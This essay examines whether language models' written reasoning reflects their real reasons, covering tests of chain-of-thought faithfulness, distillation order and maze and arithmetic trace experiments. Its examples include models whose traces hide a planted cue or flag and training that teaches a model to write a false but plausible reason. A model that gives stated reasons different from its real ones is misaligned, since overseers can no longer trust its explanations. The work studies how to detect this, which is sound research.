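The order of the target text determines whether the explanation can influence the answer. If the answer comes first, the loss is −log p(a | x) − log p(r | x, a), and the model produces the answer before any of the explanation. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) trains the model to produce the label and the rationale as separate outputs, each with its own prefix, and adds the two losses together, with a weight on the rationale loss. The model can then produce labels without rationales when it is in use.

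*SCOTT* (2023) rejects both methods because the rationale cannot affect the decision in either. A post-hoc explanation can still be faithful, but nothing in these methods ensures that it is.

Models, at least small ones, are often more accurate when trained to give the answer before the explanation rather than after it. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on a larger model's explanations for three sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, GPT-2 scored 63.1% with no explanations, 67.2% with explanations before the answer and 70.9% with explanations after it. Answer-first training also did better for the other models and datasets. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) found a similar result with a two-billion-parameter video model and 900 training examples. Training with explanations before the answer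 made the model worse, partly by biasing it towards the last option.

Wadhwa and colleagues also shuffled the words of each explanation before training. GPT-2's score on the same questions fell to 34.6% when the shuffled text came before the answer, but only to 69.6% when it came after. This suggests that the models trained to explain first depended on what they had written, but it doesn't show that they reasoned their way to the answer. In the paper's printed example, the explanation placed before the answer begins "The answer is B because". If many explanations start this way, the model picks its answer when it first writes B, and the rest of the explanation is post-hoc in either order.

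Other models also appear to settle on an answer early. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that was committed to its answer by the first step of one trace but kept generating text. Putting the explanation first allows it to affect the answer but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, trained two models of about seven billion parameters on the same explanations, placed both before and after the answer. One task was to decide whether a picture supports a sentence. Before training, the stronger model gave the same answer in both orders for 58.1% of the pictures that contradicted the sentence. After training, it did so for 93.5%.

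Liang and colleagues treat giving the same answer in both orders as a sign of faithfulness, but a model that ignores its explanations would also do this. On another task, the weaker model gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time before fine-tuning but got only 0.8% of the answers right, because it nearly always chose the first picture.

### When the template gives the wrong reason

The refund program produces both the decisions and their explanations. Developers often have only past decisions made by people, and may add explanations from a rule-based template afterwards. Those explanations are incomplete if the people also considered something that the template leaves out.

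Suppose the shop's staff made the 10,000 decisions. They refused all 3,000 late orders and every order from the 1,000 flagged customers, including 700 that were on time. If the template reports the dates and the actual decision, 700 explanations will read like this: "12 does not exceed 30, so the refund is refused."

Of the 7,000 decisions that follow "does not exceed", 10% are refusals. A model that relies only on its trace can at best give refusal a probability of 0.1, for an average loss of 0.325 on these decisions. A model that also checks the flag can reduce this loss to almost zero, so training now favours using information outside the trace. Similarly, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model could do better by ignoring the noisy steps it had written. The contradictions are at least visible to anyone who reads the data.

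The developer might remove these 700 examples as errors. Every remaining explanation is then valid, but 300 of them are for flagged customers with late orders, whom the staff may have refused because of the flag. All 300 were refused, so training does not penalize a model that refuses every flagged customer, and the developer has deleted the examples that would have distinguished the two rules.

The worst choice is to make the explanation fit the decision. The developer could add a second template, "The item shows signs of use, so the refund is refused", and apply it whenever the staff refused an order that was on time. The data would then look consistent, but the model would have to use the flag to predict when the new sentence appears. Once it has written that sentence, "refused" follows. Training therefore teaches the model to recognise a flagged customer and write a false but acceptable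 reason. Editing that reason might well change the decision, so the model would pass a test of whether its answer depends on the trace.

Having a language model write explanations for known answers can introduce the same fault. For two of their three tasks, Liang and colleagues had a model write the training explanations after seeing the correct answer, so that the explanations would support it. But an explanation can support the answer without giving the reason for the label. In all these cases, the explanation depends on the answer when the developer creates the data, even if the explanation comes before the answer in the training text.

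## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers cannot yet compare a model's explanation with its real reasons directly, so they change the reasoning trace or the question and check whether the answer responds as it would if the explanation were true. Lanham and colleagues present their tests as ways to rule out particular failures, not as proof of faithfulness. Researchers developed most of these tests for free-form reasoning, and several can mislead when a model has learned a template.

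### Cutting the trace and inserting mistakes

To find out when a model settles on its answer, Lanham and colleagues had a model with 175 billion parameters write 100 traces for each multiple-choice question. They cut each trace after every sentence and asked for the answer each time. For a trace of n sentences, they measured:

```
match(k) = share of traces whose answer after k sentences
           equals the answer after all n
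```

If the match rate is high from the start, the later sentences make little difference to the answer and the reasoning is probably post-hoc. The researchers plotted the match rate against the fraction of the trace kept and measured the area above the curve. An area of zero means the answer never changed. The area was 0.44 for the algebra problems but only 0.02 for easy school science questions. How much a trace improves accuracy is a poor predictor of this area. On a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the area was 0.26, the second highest of the eight tasks.

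Another test was to replace one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there. In the problem about televisions, 24% was changed to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The area above the curve was again largest for algebra (0.52) and smallest for easy science (0.07).

If the answer stays the same after a mistake is added to the trace, the model may have ignored the trace, or noticed the mistake and corrected it. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) treats robustness to such mistakes as a strength, and measures it by dividing accuracy with the corrupted trace by accuracy with the original. A high ratio is good if we want the right answer, but the same behaviour counts against the model in a test of whether it uses its trace.

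Templates make truncation harder to interpret. In the refund data, "so the refund is" always follows a comparison, so if we cut the trace after "The order is 41 days old" and ask for the decision, the model has to continue a text unlike any in its training. Templates also make mistakes easier to insert, because we can change the order's age from 41 to 12 and leave every other word alone. But the edited trace then contradicts the customer's record, and no trace in the training data did that.

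### Paraphrase, filler and broken format

A model could also encode useful information in its choice of words. To check for this, Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the beginning of each trace without access to the question, then let the original model finish. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording probably carried no hidden information. They did not reword whole traces, because the answer nearly always appears in the last sentences.

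They also replaced traces with rows of dots, to test whether extra tokens help by giving the model more room to compute. The dots did not improve accuracy. But Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points from filler that was the same for every question. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains on four families of tasks, but only when the filler came between the question and the answer. A current model that does well with filler may therefore be doing some computation that its written reasoning doesn't show.

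A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that an altered trace may lower accuracy because content is missing or because the model has trouble reading what replaced it. Baherwani and colleagues give a clear example of the second cause. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right. Filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to nearly zero, although none of the filler contained information about the problem. With those three kinds of list, the model produced long outputs instead of short answers.

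A rigidly trained model is especially prone to this. Suppose we reword the refund explanation as "The customer bought this 41 days ago, which is past the 30-day limit". A model that has seen only one wording may fail to give a usable decision, even if it normally bases its decision on its trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) found a similar weakness to changes in the question. The exact-match rate of two models fell from 100% to almost zero as the researchers inserted, deleted and altered tokens at noise levels of up to 30%.

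As a precaution, the tester can count how many outputs are still recognisable decisions, and can compare only the probabilities of "refused" and "granted" instead of waiting for the model to write one. The tester can also make the altered format familiar to the model beforehand. In *Reading Between the Dots*, each prompt included five worked examples that already contained filler.

He and colleagues also work out when removing a trace must lower accuracy. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. A model that answers without using the content of its trace can't exceed this ceiling, however it was trained. One of their tasks, multiplying a long series of elements from a mathematical group, has a ceiling equal to chance. Small models trained to write out the running product solved this task at every length tested, but fell to chance when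 the researchers erased the trace.

On two sets of mathematics problems, where the ceiling is unknown, erasing the trace lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the trace's sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the trace did. When only the beginning of the trace was kept, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. A steep drop after truncation may therefore mean only that the cut removed the answer.

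The refund decision is simple enough to have a ceiling of 100%, meaning that a model could lose its whole trace and still decide correctly. We therefore can't use He and colleagues' theorem to determine whether a refund model uses its trace. When a trace is necessary, the theorem still doesn't guarantee that it is faithful or even readable.

### Planted cues

A cue is a hint planted in a prompt to test whether a model admits being influenced by it. The researcher first asks a question without the cue, then adds something like "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", where A is not the answer the model gave. If the model switches to A, the cue influenced it. The score is the share of these cases in which the trace acknowledges the cue:

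```
admission rate = influenced cases that admit the cue
                 / all influenced cases
```

The measured rate at which models acknowledge a cue's influence depends heavily on the method used to judge it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 influenced cases from 12 reasoning models. A search for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models to judge the cases the search missed raised it to 82.6%. A separate model, asked whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. For cues that exploit a model's tendency to agree with someone, the panel method gave 97.3% and the separate judge 53.9%, mostly because they disagreed about passing mentions. One model ranked first by the panel method and seventh by the separate judge.

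Researchers also dispute what a low rate means. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that at least 80% of influenced traces from three small models contained no admission of the cue. They argue that many of these traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. Replacing such traces with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. They also sampled repeatedly from one model. When the cue came from the professor, the chance of at least one admission rose to close to 90% over 16 traces, but when the cue was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, additional samples barely raised it.

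The automatic judge was unreliable, with a precision of 36%, but the results of the other tests held on traces with no words from the cue. I think these results are good evidence that a trace can omit a cause and still affect the answer, but weaker evidence that such a trace is a good explanation, since the omitted cause may be the one a reader most needs to know.

The refund template has no slot for the customer's flag, so a model that keeps to the template will have an admission rate of zero. Repeated sampling wouldn't help, because every sample has the same three sentences. Adding a slot that reports the flag could raise the rate to 100%, but the model might fill it by copying the record whether or not the flag affected the decision. The tester would also need to count how often the model cites the flag as a reason when removing it doesn't change the decision.

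### Predicting the model's answer

An explanation is useful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do. This property is called simulatability, and the observer is often another model. Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, measure it with a simple form of leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS):

```
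LAS = Acc(q, r → a) − Acc(q → a)
```

Here q is the question, r the explanation and a the model's own answer, which may be wrong. The first term is how often the observer predicts that answer from the question and explanation, and the second is how often it does so from the question alone. If an observer predicts 80% of refund decisions from the customer's record and 100% after also reading the explanation, LAS is 0.20. But the explanation contains the word "refused" or "granted", so the score would be just as high if the flag had determined every decision.

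Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, designed the original version to deal with this problem. An explanation "leaks" if the observer can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. They calculate the gain separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then take the plain average:

```
LAS = ½ (gain for non-leaking explanations
         + gain for leaking explanations)
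```

The simple form has the same name but does not adjust for leakage. For templates, however, the adjustment hardly works either. Every refund explanation leaks, even if we delete the final word, because "exceeds" reveals the decision. The non-leaking group is then empty, so its average is undefined. If 100 of 10,000 explanations were garbled and did not leak, those 100 would determine half of the score. The human explanations in *e-SNLI* have a similar problem because they nearly always reveal the label. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage may make the averaging ineffective.

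Cheating is harder when the observer sees explanations of some cases and must predict the model's answers on others. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using language models as observers. On several datasets, observers who knew only the task and the names of the possible answers scored above 70%, apparently by solving the task themselves. When the names were replaced with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanation only named the predicted class. This explanation showed what each label stood for but nothing about how the model worked. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing on more of the model's errors.

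For the refund model, the new cases should include flagged customers who are still within the 30-day limit. An observer who has read that a refund was refused because 41 days exceeds 30 will expect a customer on day 12 to get one. If the model refuses because of the flag, the observer's prediction is wrong, which shows that the explanation was misleading.

### Causal mediation

Causal mediation analysis separates the influence of a question that runs through the trace from the influence that bypasses it. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, start with a question X₀ and its trace R₀, then make an altered question X₁ with a different trace R₁. For example, they change "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune, who is also a sea god. They then mix the questions and traces and measure how often the model still gives the original correct answer:

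```
direct effect   = Acc(X₀, R₀) − Acc(X₁, R₀)
indirect effect = Acc(X₀, R₀) − Acc(X₀, R₁)
```

In the refund example, X₀ could be an order 41 days old and X₁ the same order at 12 days. If the model's decision depends only on its trace, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 1. If it depends only on the record, the values are reversed.

On grade-school mathematics, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 percentage points and a direct effect of 1.0. For GPT-4, the figures were 21.0 and 30.0. GPT-4 tended to treat the substituted steps as wrong and continue with correct ones, so its lower indirect effect partly reflects its ability to detect errors. Paul and colleagues define faithfulness as how reliably a model uses its steps to reach a correct answer, which is narrower than whether those steps give a true account of its reasons.

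The difference matters when a trace transmits the effect of a cause without naming the cause. Zaman and Srivastava used the same method on cues, changing the question only by adding or removing the hint. In every model and dataset they first tested, traces that did not mention the professor's hint still raised the probability of the hinted answer. A refund model that writes "exceeds" because of the flag would likewise show a large indirect effect, although its stated reason is false.

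Mediation suits templates better than paraphrase or filler does, because R₀ and R₁ have the same format and differ only in the values that fill their slots. One weakness, which it shares with inserting mistakes, is that the substituted trace disagrees with the record.

### A measure of dependence between steps

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, proposed a different kind of measure. A language model first draws a graph of which steps in a trace logically support which others. The researchers then compare how the tested model predicts each step when it can see all earlier steps, only the supporting ones, or none. They measure the difference between these predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. D₁ is the total dependence on earlier steps outside the logical support, and D₂ is the dependence on the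 supporting steps:

```
unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)
inefficiency   = dependence in steps that do not lead to the answer
                 / (D₁ + D₂)
```

To check the first score, Liu and colleagues told a model privately that an expert agreed with its answer and instructed it not to mention this. On one set of mathematics problems, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%. Giving the model a private outline of the solution raised unfaithfulness over the whole trace from 17.7% to 18.9%. Both increases are small, but they occurred where expected. Neither score was consistently related to whether answers were correct. One round of standard fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions raised unfaithfulness from 17.3% to 19.8% on the same problems and left it almost unchanged on another set.

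The measure works poorly when the sentences always come in the same order. "The limit is 30 days" follows from the shop's policy, not from the sentence about the order's age. But in a template-trained model's training data, the age always comes first. Suppose that, after "The", the model gives "limit" a probability of 0.999 with the first sentence in view and 0.01 without it, when it predicts "order" instead. That token alone adds about 4.6 to D₁, although the model has only learned which sentence comes second. The third sentence adds to D₂ in the same way, since it would be unlikely straight after the question. The ratio therefore reflects sentence order more than reasons.

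D₁ does not directly count use of the flag, because the flag is part of the question, which stays visible in every comparison. Inefficiency does not help either, because every sentence in the refund template leads to the decision, so the score is always zero.

### How two tests can disagree

Suppose we test two refund models on 100 unflagged customers whose orders are 12 days old. Both models correctly grant all 100 refunds. When a customer has a flag, it determines whether Model A writes "exceeds", and Model A bases its decision on that word. Model B compares the dates internally, decides, and then writes the template, which has no effect on its decision.

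In the mistake test, we change the comparison in the trace to "12 exceeds 30" and let the model finish. In the cue test, we add the flag to the customer's record and run the model again from the start.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change after the mistake | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Decisions that change after adding the flag | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Changed decisions whose trace admits the flag | 0 of 100 | None to count |
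| Result of the mistake test | Uses its trace | Ignores its trace |
| Result of the cue test | Hides a cause | No hidden cause found |

Model A does better on the mistake test and Model B on the cue test. Model B's explanation is post-hoc, but it states the rule the model follows. Model A's explanation causes the decision but gives the wrong reason for it. B's explanation is better for a customer who wants to know why the shop refused a refund. Model A is easier to work with for a developer who wants to control decisions by correcting the trace.

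A program can check validity exactly in both cases by matching each slot against the record and redoing the comparison. It would catch Model A writing "12 exceeds 30" for a flagged customer, but it would pass the explanation for refusing the same customer on day 41, because 41 does exceed 30. A thousand valid explanations of late orders are therefore very little evidence about whether the model uses the flag.

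### Which tests would support a claim of faithfulness?

The test set should therefore contain many cases in which the stated rule and its likely alternatives give different decisions. For the shop, these are flagged customers with on-time orders and unflagged customers with late ones, including orders just inside and just outside the limit. A program should check both the slots and the decisions. If they are all correct, the flag can't explain which customers were refused and which were refunded in these cases.

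The tester should also vary facts that the template leaves out, such as the flag, the price or the customer's name. Under the shop's policy, none of these should change a slot or a decision. This is the cue test, except that the explanation isn't required to mention the cue, because a fixed template has no place for it. This test can find only causes that someone thought to vary.

To show that the model reasons through its trace, and not only that the trace describes the right rule, the tester also needs to check whether the decision depends on the trace (mediation). The tester can replace the order's age and the comparison in the trace with those from another order, while leaving the record unchanged. Changing 41 to 12, with the comparison to match, should change the decision. Changing 41 to 45 serves as a control and should not. If the control also disrupts the decision, the model is reacting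 to the conflict with the record or to the unfamiliar text, and the first result is hard to interpret.

Finally, the tests need to be checked. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to create pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful, then counts how often a metric scores that one higher. The shop could fine-tune one model on records where only the dates determine the decision and another on records where only the flag determines it, with the same template for both. A test that gives the two models similar scores should not be used to judge the shop's actual model.

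## Do small models trained on solver-written steps follow those steps?

When a model is trained on a solver's steps, a checker built on the solver's rules can test every step the model writes. Two studies that share two authors use this method on small models, one with mazes and the other with arithmetic word problems. The models are trained from scratch on these problems alone, so earlier training cannot explain the results. In both studies, the models sometimes write an invalid trace and then a correct answer. The results differ on whether a trace has to be about the problem to help.

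### Learning from the log of a maze search

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The model reads the positions of the start, the goal and the walls, then writes a trace followed by a plan, which is a series of moves. A plan is correct if it moves only between neighbouring free cells and ends at the goal, even if a shorter route exists.

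The training traces are logs of A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has explored. It gives each cell n a score:

```
f(n) = g(n) + h(n)
```

Here g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h is an estimate of the number of steps left to the goal. In these mazes, h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* takes the open cell with the lowest score, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It repeats this until it closes the goal, then traces the route back to the start. Because h never overestimates the remaining distance, the route is as short as possible.

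The log has a "create" line for each cell that joins the open list and a "close" line for each cell that A* explores. Each line gives the cell's coordinates, then g and h. In a small invented maze with the start at (1, 1) and the goal at (4, 1), the log might begin:

```
create 1 1 c0 c3
close  1 1 c0 c3
create 2 1 c1 c2
create 1 2 c1 c4
close  2 1 c1 c2
close  1 2 c1 c4
```

After closing the start, A* opens its two free neighbours. The cell at (2, 1) scores 3 and the one at (1, 2) scores 5, so A* explores (2, 1) first. That cell is a dead end, so no new "create" line follows, and A* goes back to (1, 2).

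A validator checks a model's log by replaying it line by line with its own open and closed lists. It rejects the log if a line is malformed, enters a wall, opens a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that isn't open. It also rejects the log if it never reaches the goal or if its route differs from the plan the model then writes. This last check is the most direct sign of whether the model follows its steps.

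One model learned from 500,000 mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which produces branching corridors without loops. On new mazes of this kind, 79.9% of its plans were correct, and 97.7% of the correct plans came with a valid log. Across five kinds of test maze, 42.6% of the model's responses contained no error, and another 8.2% contained a log that obeyed all the rules of the search but a plan that didn't match it. The plan therefore failed to match about one in six of the logs that obeyed the rules.

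Valid logs also became rarer on longer problems. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose A* logs were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in the same range, 67.8% of the plans were correct, and 87.9% of the correct plans had valid logs. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 16.2% of the plans were correct, and 51.8% of those had valid logs. A longer log gives the model more chances to make an error, but this explains only part of the drop in validity. At a constant error rate per token, roughly 78% of the correct plans for the longer mazes would still have had valid logs.

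Unfamiliar mazes also disrupted the length of the model's logs. The rank correlation between the lengths of the model's log and the real A* log was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on mazes with randomly placed walls. The model solved five of 100 trivially easy grids with no maze between the start and the goal, and in many cases it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

### Logs borrowed from other mazes

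Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the logs among the training mazes, so that each maze kept its correct plan but came with a well-formed, irrelevant log of a search through another maze. They repeated the comparison with models trained on random-wall mazes, and tested both sets of models on caves generated by a random walk.

| Training mazes | Training text | Correct plans, same kind of maze (%) | Correct plans, caves (%) |
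|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Plan only | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Wilson | Correct log and plan | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped log and plan | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct log and plan | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Swapped log and plan | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log. Most of their logs either began by closing a cell that wasn't the start or entered a wall. The researchers trained another pair of models for the random-wall mazes from different starting parameters, and the model trained on swapped logs again did better, with 86.8% correct plans against 64.9% for the other model.

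These results show that the model could gain most of the benefit of a log without its correct content, but not that a model trained on correct logs ignores them. A model trained on swapped logs can lower its loss by learning to ignore their content, which never helps to predict the plan. A model trained on correct logs can instead lower its loss by copying the cells of the route from the log. The two models may therefore reach similar accuracy in different ways.

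Mixing the two kinds of log worked worse than using either kind alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell when some of the logs were swapped, then rose as the swapped share approached 100%. With three-quarters swapped, 60.0% of plans were correct, and 30.3% of those had valid logs. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that logs help by being consistent, whether or not they are correct. The result resembles what Wang, Alazali and Zhong found in arithmetic experiments, where small models stopped relying on a step once it contained too many errors.

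### Rewarding the plan alone

The researchers then trained the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes 16 attempts at each maze, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The score depends on the solution, so a faulty log doesn't lower it if the plan works.

For the model trained on random-wall mazes and correct logs, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct plans with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Malformed lines were the first error in 21.7% of responses, down from 31.1%, but logs that closed a cell they had never opened became more common, rising from 18.0% to 40.2%. The model's logs thus kept better to the format while departing further from the search they were supposed to record.

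The same training did not damage the Wilson model's logs. Its accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of its correct plans with valid logs stayed at 97% to 98%. The difference may come from the mazes. A Wilson maze has only one direct route between two cells, while a grid with loops has many, so a plan may succeed there without a careful search. But the reward did not require a valid log in either case. The model trained on swapped Wilson logs improved from 83.3% to 99.5% without ever writing a valid log.

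### Word problems with checkable steps

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a program called iGSM that generates school-style word problems together with their solutions. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used it for *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Their worked example asks how many organs there are in each salt marsh. It states that:

- each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each salt marsh
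- each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine)
- each estuary has two walruses
- the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.

The biology is nonsense, and the arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 is 16. The solution defines one quantity per sentence, in the form "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18", and proceeds as follows:

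| Symbol | Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea in each manatee | 18 |
| A | Manatees in each salt marsh | 3 + w = 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands in each manatee | A = 21 |
| m | Organs in each manatee | Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| z | Organs in each salt marsh | A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

This counts as five operations. The problem never states the last two quantities, so the model has to infer that ilea and salivary glands are both organs, and that the total for a marsh is the number of manatees times the number of organs in each. The walruses are irrelevant, so the solution leaves them out.

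A program applies four checks to each trace. Every symbol must be defined before it is used, each step must use exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, the arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end with the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 fails the arithmetic check. Defining m as A + w when the problem prescribes Q instead of A fails the input check, even though A and Q are both 21. The program doesn't check which operation combines the inputs, so a trace can occasionally pass all four checks and still give a wrong answer.

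The models have 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2, and were trained on problems with at most 15 operations. Models trained on correct traces solved 98.8% of problems with 15 operations, and only 0.5% of their correct answers had invalid traces. At 20 operations, accuracy fell to 83.3% and the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose to 7.5%. At 23 operations, accuracy was 58.0% and the invalid share was 31.6%. Doubling the amount of training changed little.

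The difficulties began outside the training range, as they mostly did for the Wilson mazes. Small models can reproduce a solver's steps almost perfectly on familiar problems. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) also found this for shortest-path questions, where the trained models' correct answers mostly came with perfect traces.

### What the invalid traces contain

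At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with an invalid trace. The program could not parse 352 of these traces. Another 384 had no errors in their symbols or arithmetic but did not match the problem. Nearly all of these 384 traces used a wrong input at some step. In 234 of them, the mistake did not change the value, for example because the model used an owl's cells where it needed the owl's organs and both were zero. In 119, a wrong value was later multiplied by zero.

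Most of these traces are therefore bad derivations whose own arithmetic still leads to the correct answer. A model that depended entirely on its written steps would make such mistakes too, and would still answer correctly when they were harmless. The 31.6% measures how often a correct answer comes with an untrustworthy trace, not how often the model ignored its trace.

Validity also remained a useful predictor of whether the answer was correct. At 23 operations, 94% of the traces that passed the checks came with a correct answer, compared with 32% of those that failed. But a correct answer became weaker evidence of a valid trace as the problems got harder.

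The exact figure depends on the model. Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step was valid, and reported 76.8% at 23 operations. So at most 23% of their model's correct answers can have had invalid traces, even if all its other answers were right. By the same standard, the model in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* got 39.7%, although it was trained with the same recipe. Both models' accuracy fell beyond the training range, but it may fall less in a better-trained model.

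### Shuffled and swapped solutions

Puduppully and colleagues also damaged the training traces in two ways. For shuffled traces, they randomly reordered the tokens in the first part of the solution and left the remaining sentences intact. For swapped traces, they replaced the solution with one from another problem. They compared the results with those of a model trained to give only the answer.

| Training trace | Correct answers, up to 15 operations (%) | Exactly 15 (%) | 20 (%) | 23 (%) |
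|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time, because any product with a zero factor is zero. The swapped model's scores beyond the training range are therefore close to what guessing would achieve.

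None of the models trained on shuffled or swapped traces wrote a valid trace. Yet shuffling the first 10% of the sentences barely hurt performance, and with 30% shuffled the model still did three times as well on 15-operation problems as the model with no trace. In one printed example, the model writes a jumble of words and numbers, followed by a series of normal sentences. These sentences take the values 13 and 22 from the jumble, and both are correct for quantities that the problem requires. In another example, the model takes 5 where it needs 19, does the remaining arithmetic correctly and gets a wrong answer. In both cases, the later steps seem to depend on text that a person could hardly read.

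The swapped model's traces contained even less. For a problem about shark bones and another about the animals in a newt enclosure, it wrote almost the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth, in which every quantity was zero. It then gave the correct answers, 11 and 7. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations this way, 82.3% of those with seven and 29.7% of those with eleven. Matching each borrowed solution to the length of the real one made little difference.

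A refund decision takes only one comparison, so it would be among the easiest of these problems. A model trained on explanations from other customers' cases could probably still learn to decide correctly. It would then give a customer on day 41 the right decision, but with an explanation that cites another customer's dates.

### Why mazes and word problems give different results

Swapped logs raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%. Swapped solutions to word problems lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 81.7% and didn't help on harder problems either.

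Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the harder tests are hard for different reasons. An unfamiliar type of maze has a new layout on a grid of the same size, while a longer word problem requires more operations in sequence. When a calculation is too long for a model to do internally, the model needs intermediate results, which a solution to another problem doesn't supply. The gradual decline between four and eleven operations fits this explanation. But Valmeekam and colleagues report the test on longer mazes only for correct logs, so these experiments don't show whether swapped logs would also stop helping when the search gets longer.

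This explanation does not cover the difference on familiar problems, where the two baselines probably matter. The model that learned word problems without any trace already solved nearly all the short ones, so adding a useless trace could do little except lower accuracy. The maze model that learned only from plans had hardly learned the task, so a log from the wrong maze could still help, because it shows thousands of times which coordinates are neighbours and how the distances change from cell to cell.

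Another experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues supports this account. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the logs written as sentences. Its accuracy on new Wilson mazes was 99.7% after training on plans alone, 98.0% with swapped logs and 100.0% with correct logs. On caves, swapped logs reduced accuracy to 38.1%, compared with 61.5% for plans alone. They consider these results consistent with their main findings because models trained on swapped logs still did far better than the original Qwen model, which solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes. They also note that Qwen may have seen mazes before. But if swapped logs help only a model that hasn't yet learned how a grid works, their large effect in the main experiment is weak evidence about traces in general.

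The form of the answer may also matter. A plan is a series of steps, so a model can work out each move from the moves already written. But the answer to an iGSM problem is a single number, so a model with a useless trace must do the whole calculation at once.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a broader hypothesis from Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-wrote both trace studies. He thinks the intermediate tokens fill the model's context with material that makes a good answer easier to retrieve, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory. The exact words would then matter little, though related ones might help. The maze results fit this view well, but the word problems fit it less well, since a model trained on correct steps scored 83.3% at 20 operations and one trained on well-formed but irrelevant steps scored 16.5%.

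### Planning that the trace leaves out

Ye and colleagues interpret iGSM models more favourably. Their models solved problems longer than any in training and nearly always wrote the shortest solution, without calculating unnecessary quantities. They argue that a model must identify the necessary steps before it starts writing in order to leave out the others.

They looked for this plan by probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict a property from a model's internal state. They froze the model, cut the text off at a chosen point and added the name of one quantity. A linear classifier then predicted from the model's last layer whether, for instance, the answer required that quantity. Because the added name made the input unusual, they also allowed a small adjustment to the input layer. They repeated the procedure on a model with random parameters to check that the classifier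 and the adjustment couldn't produce the results on their own.

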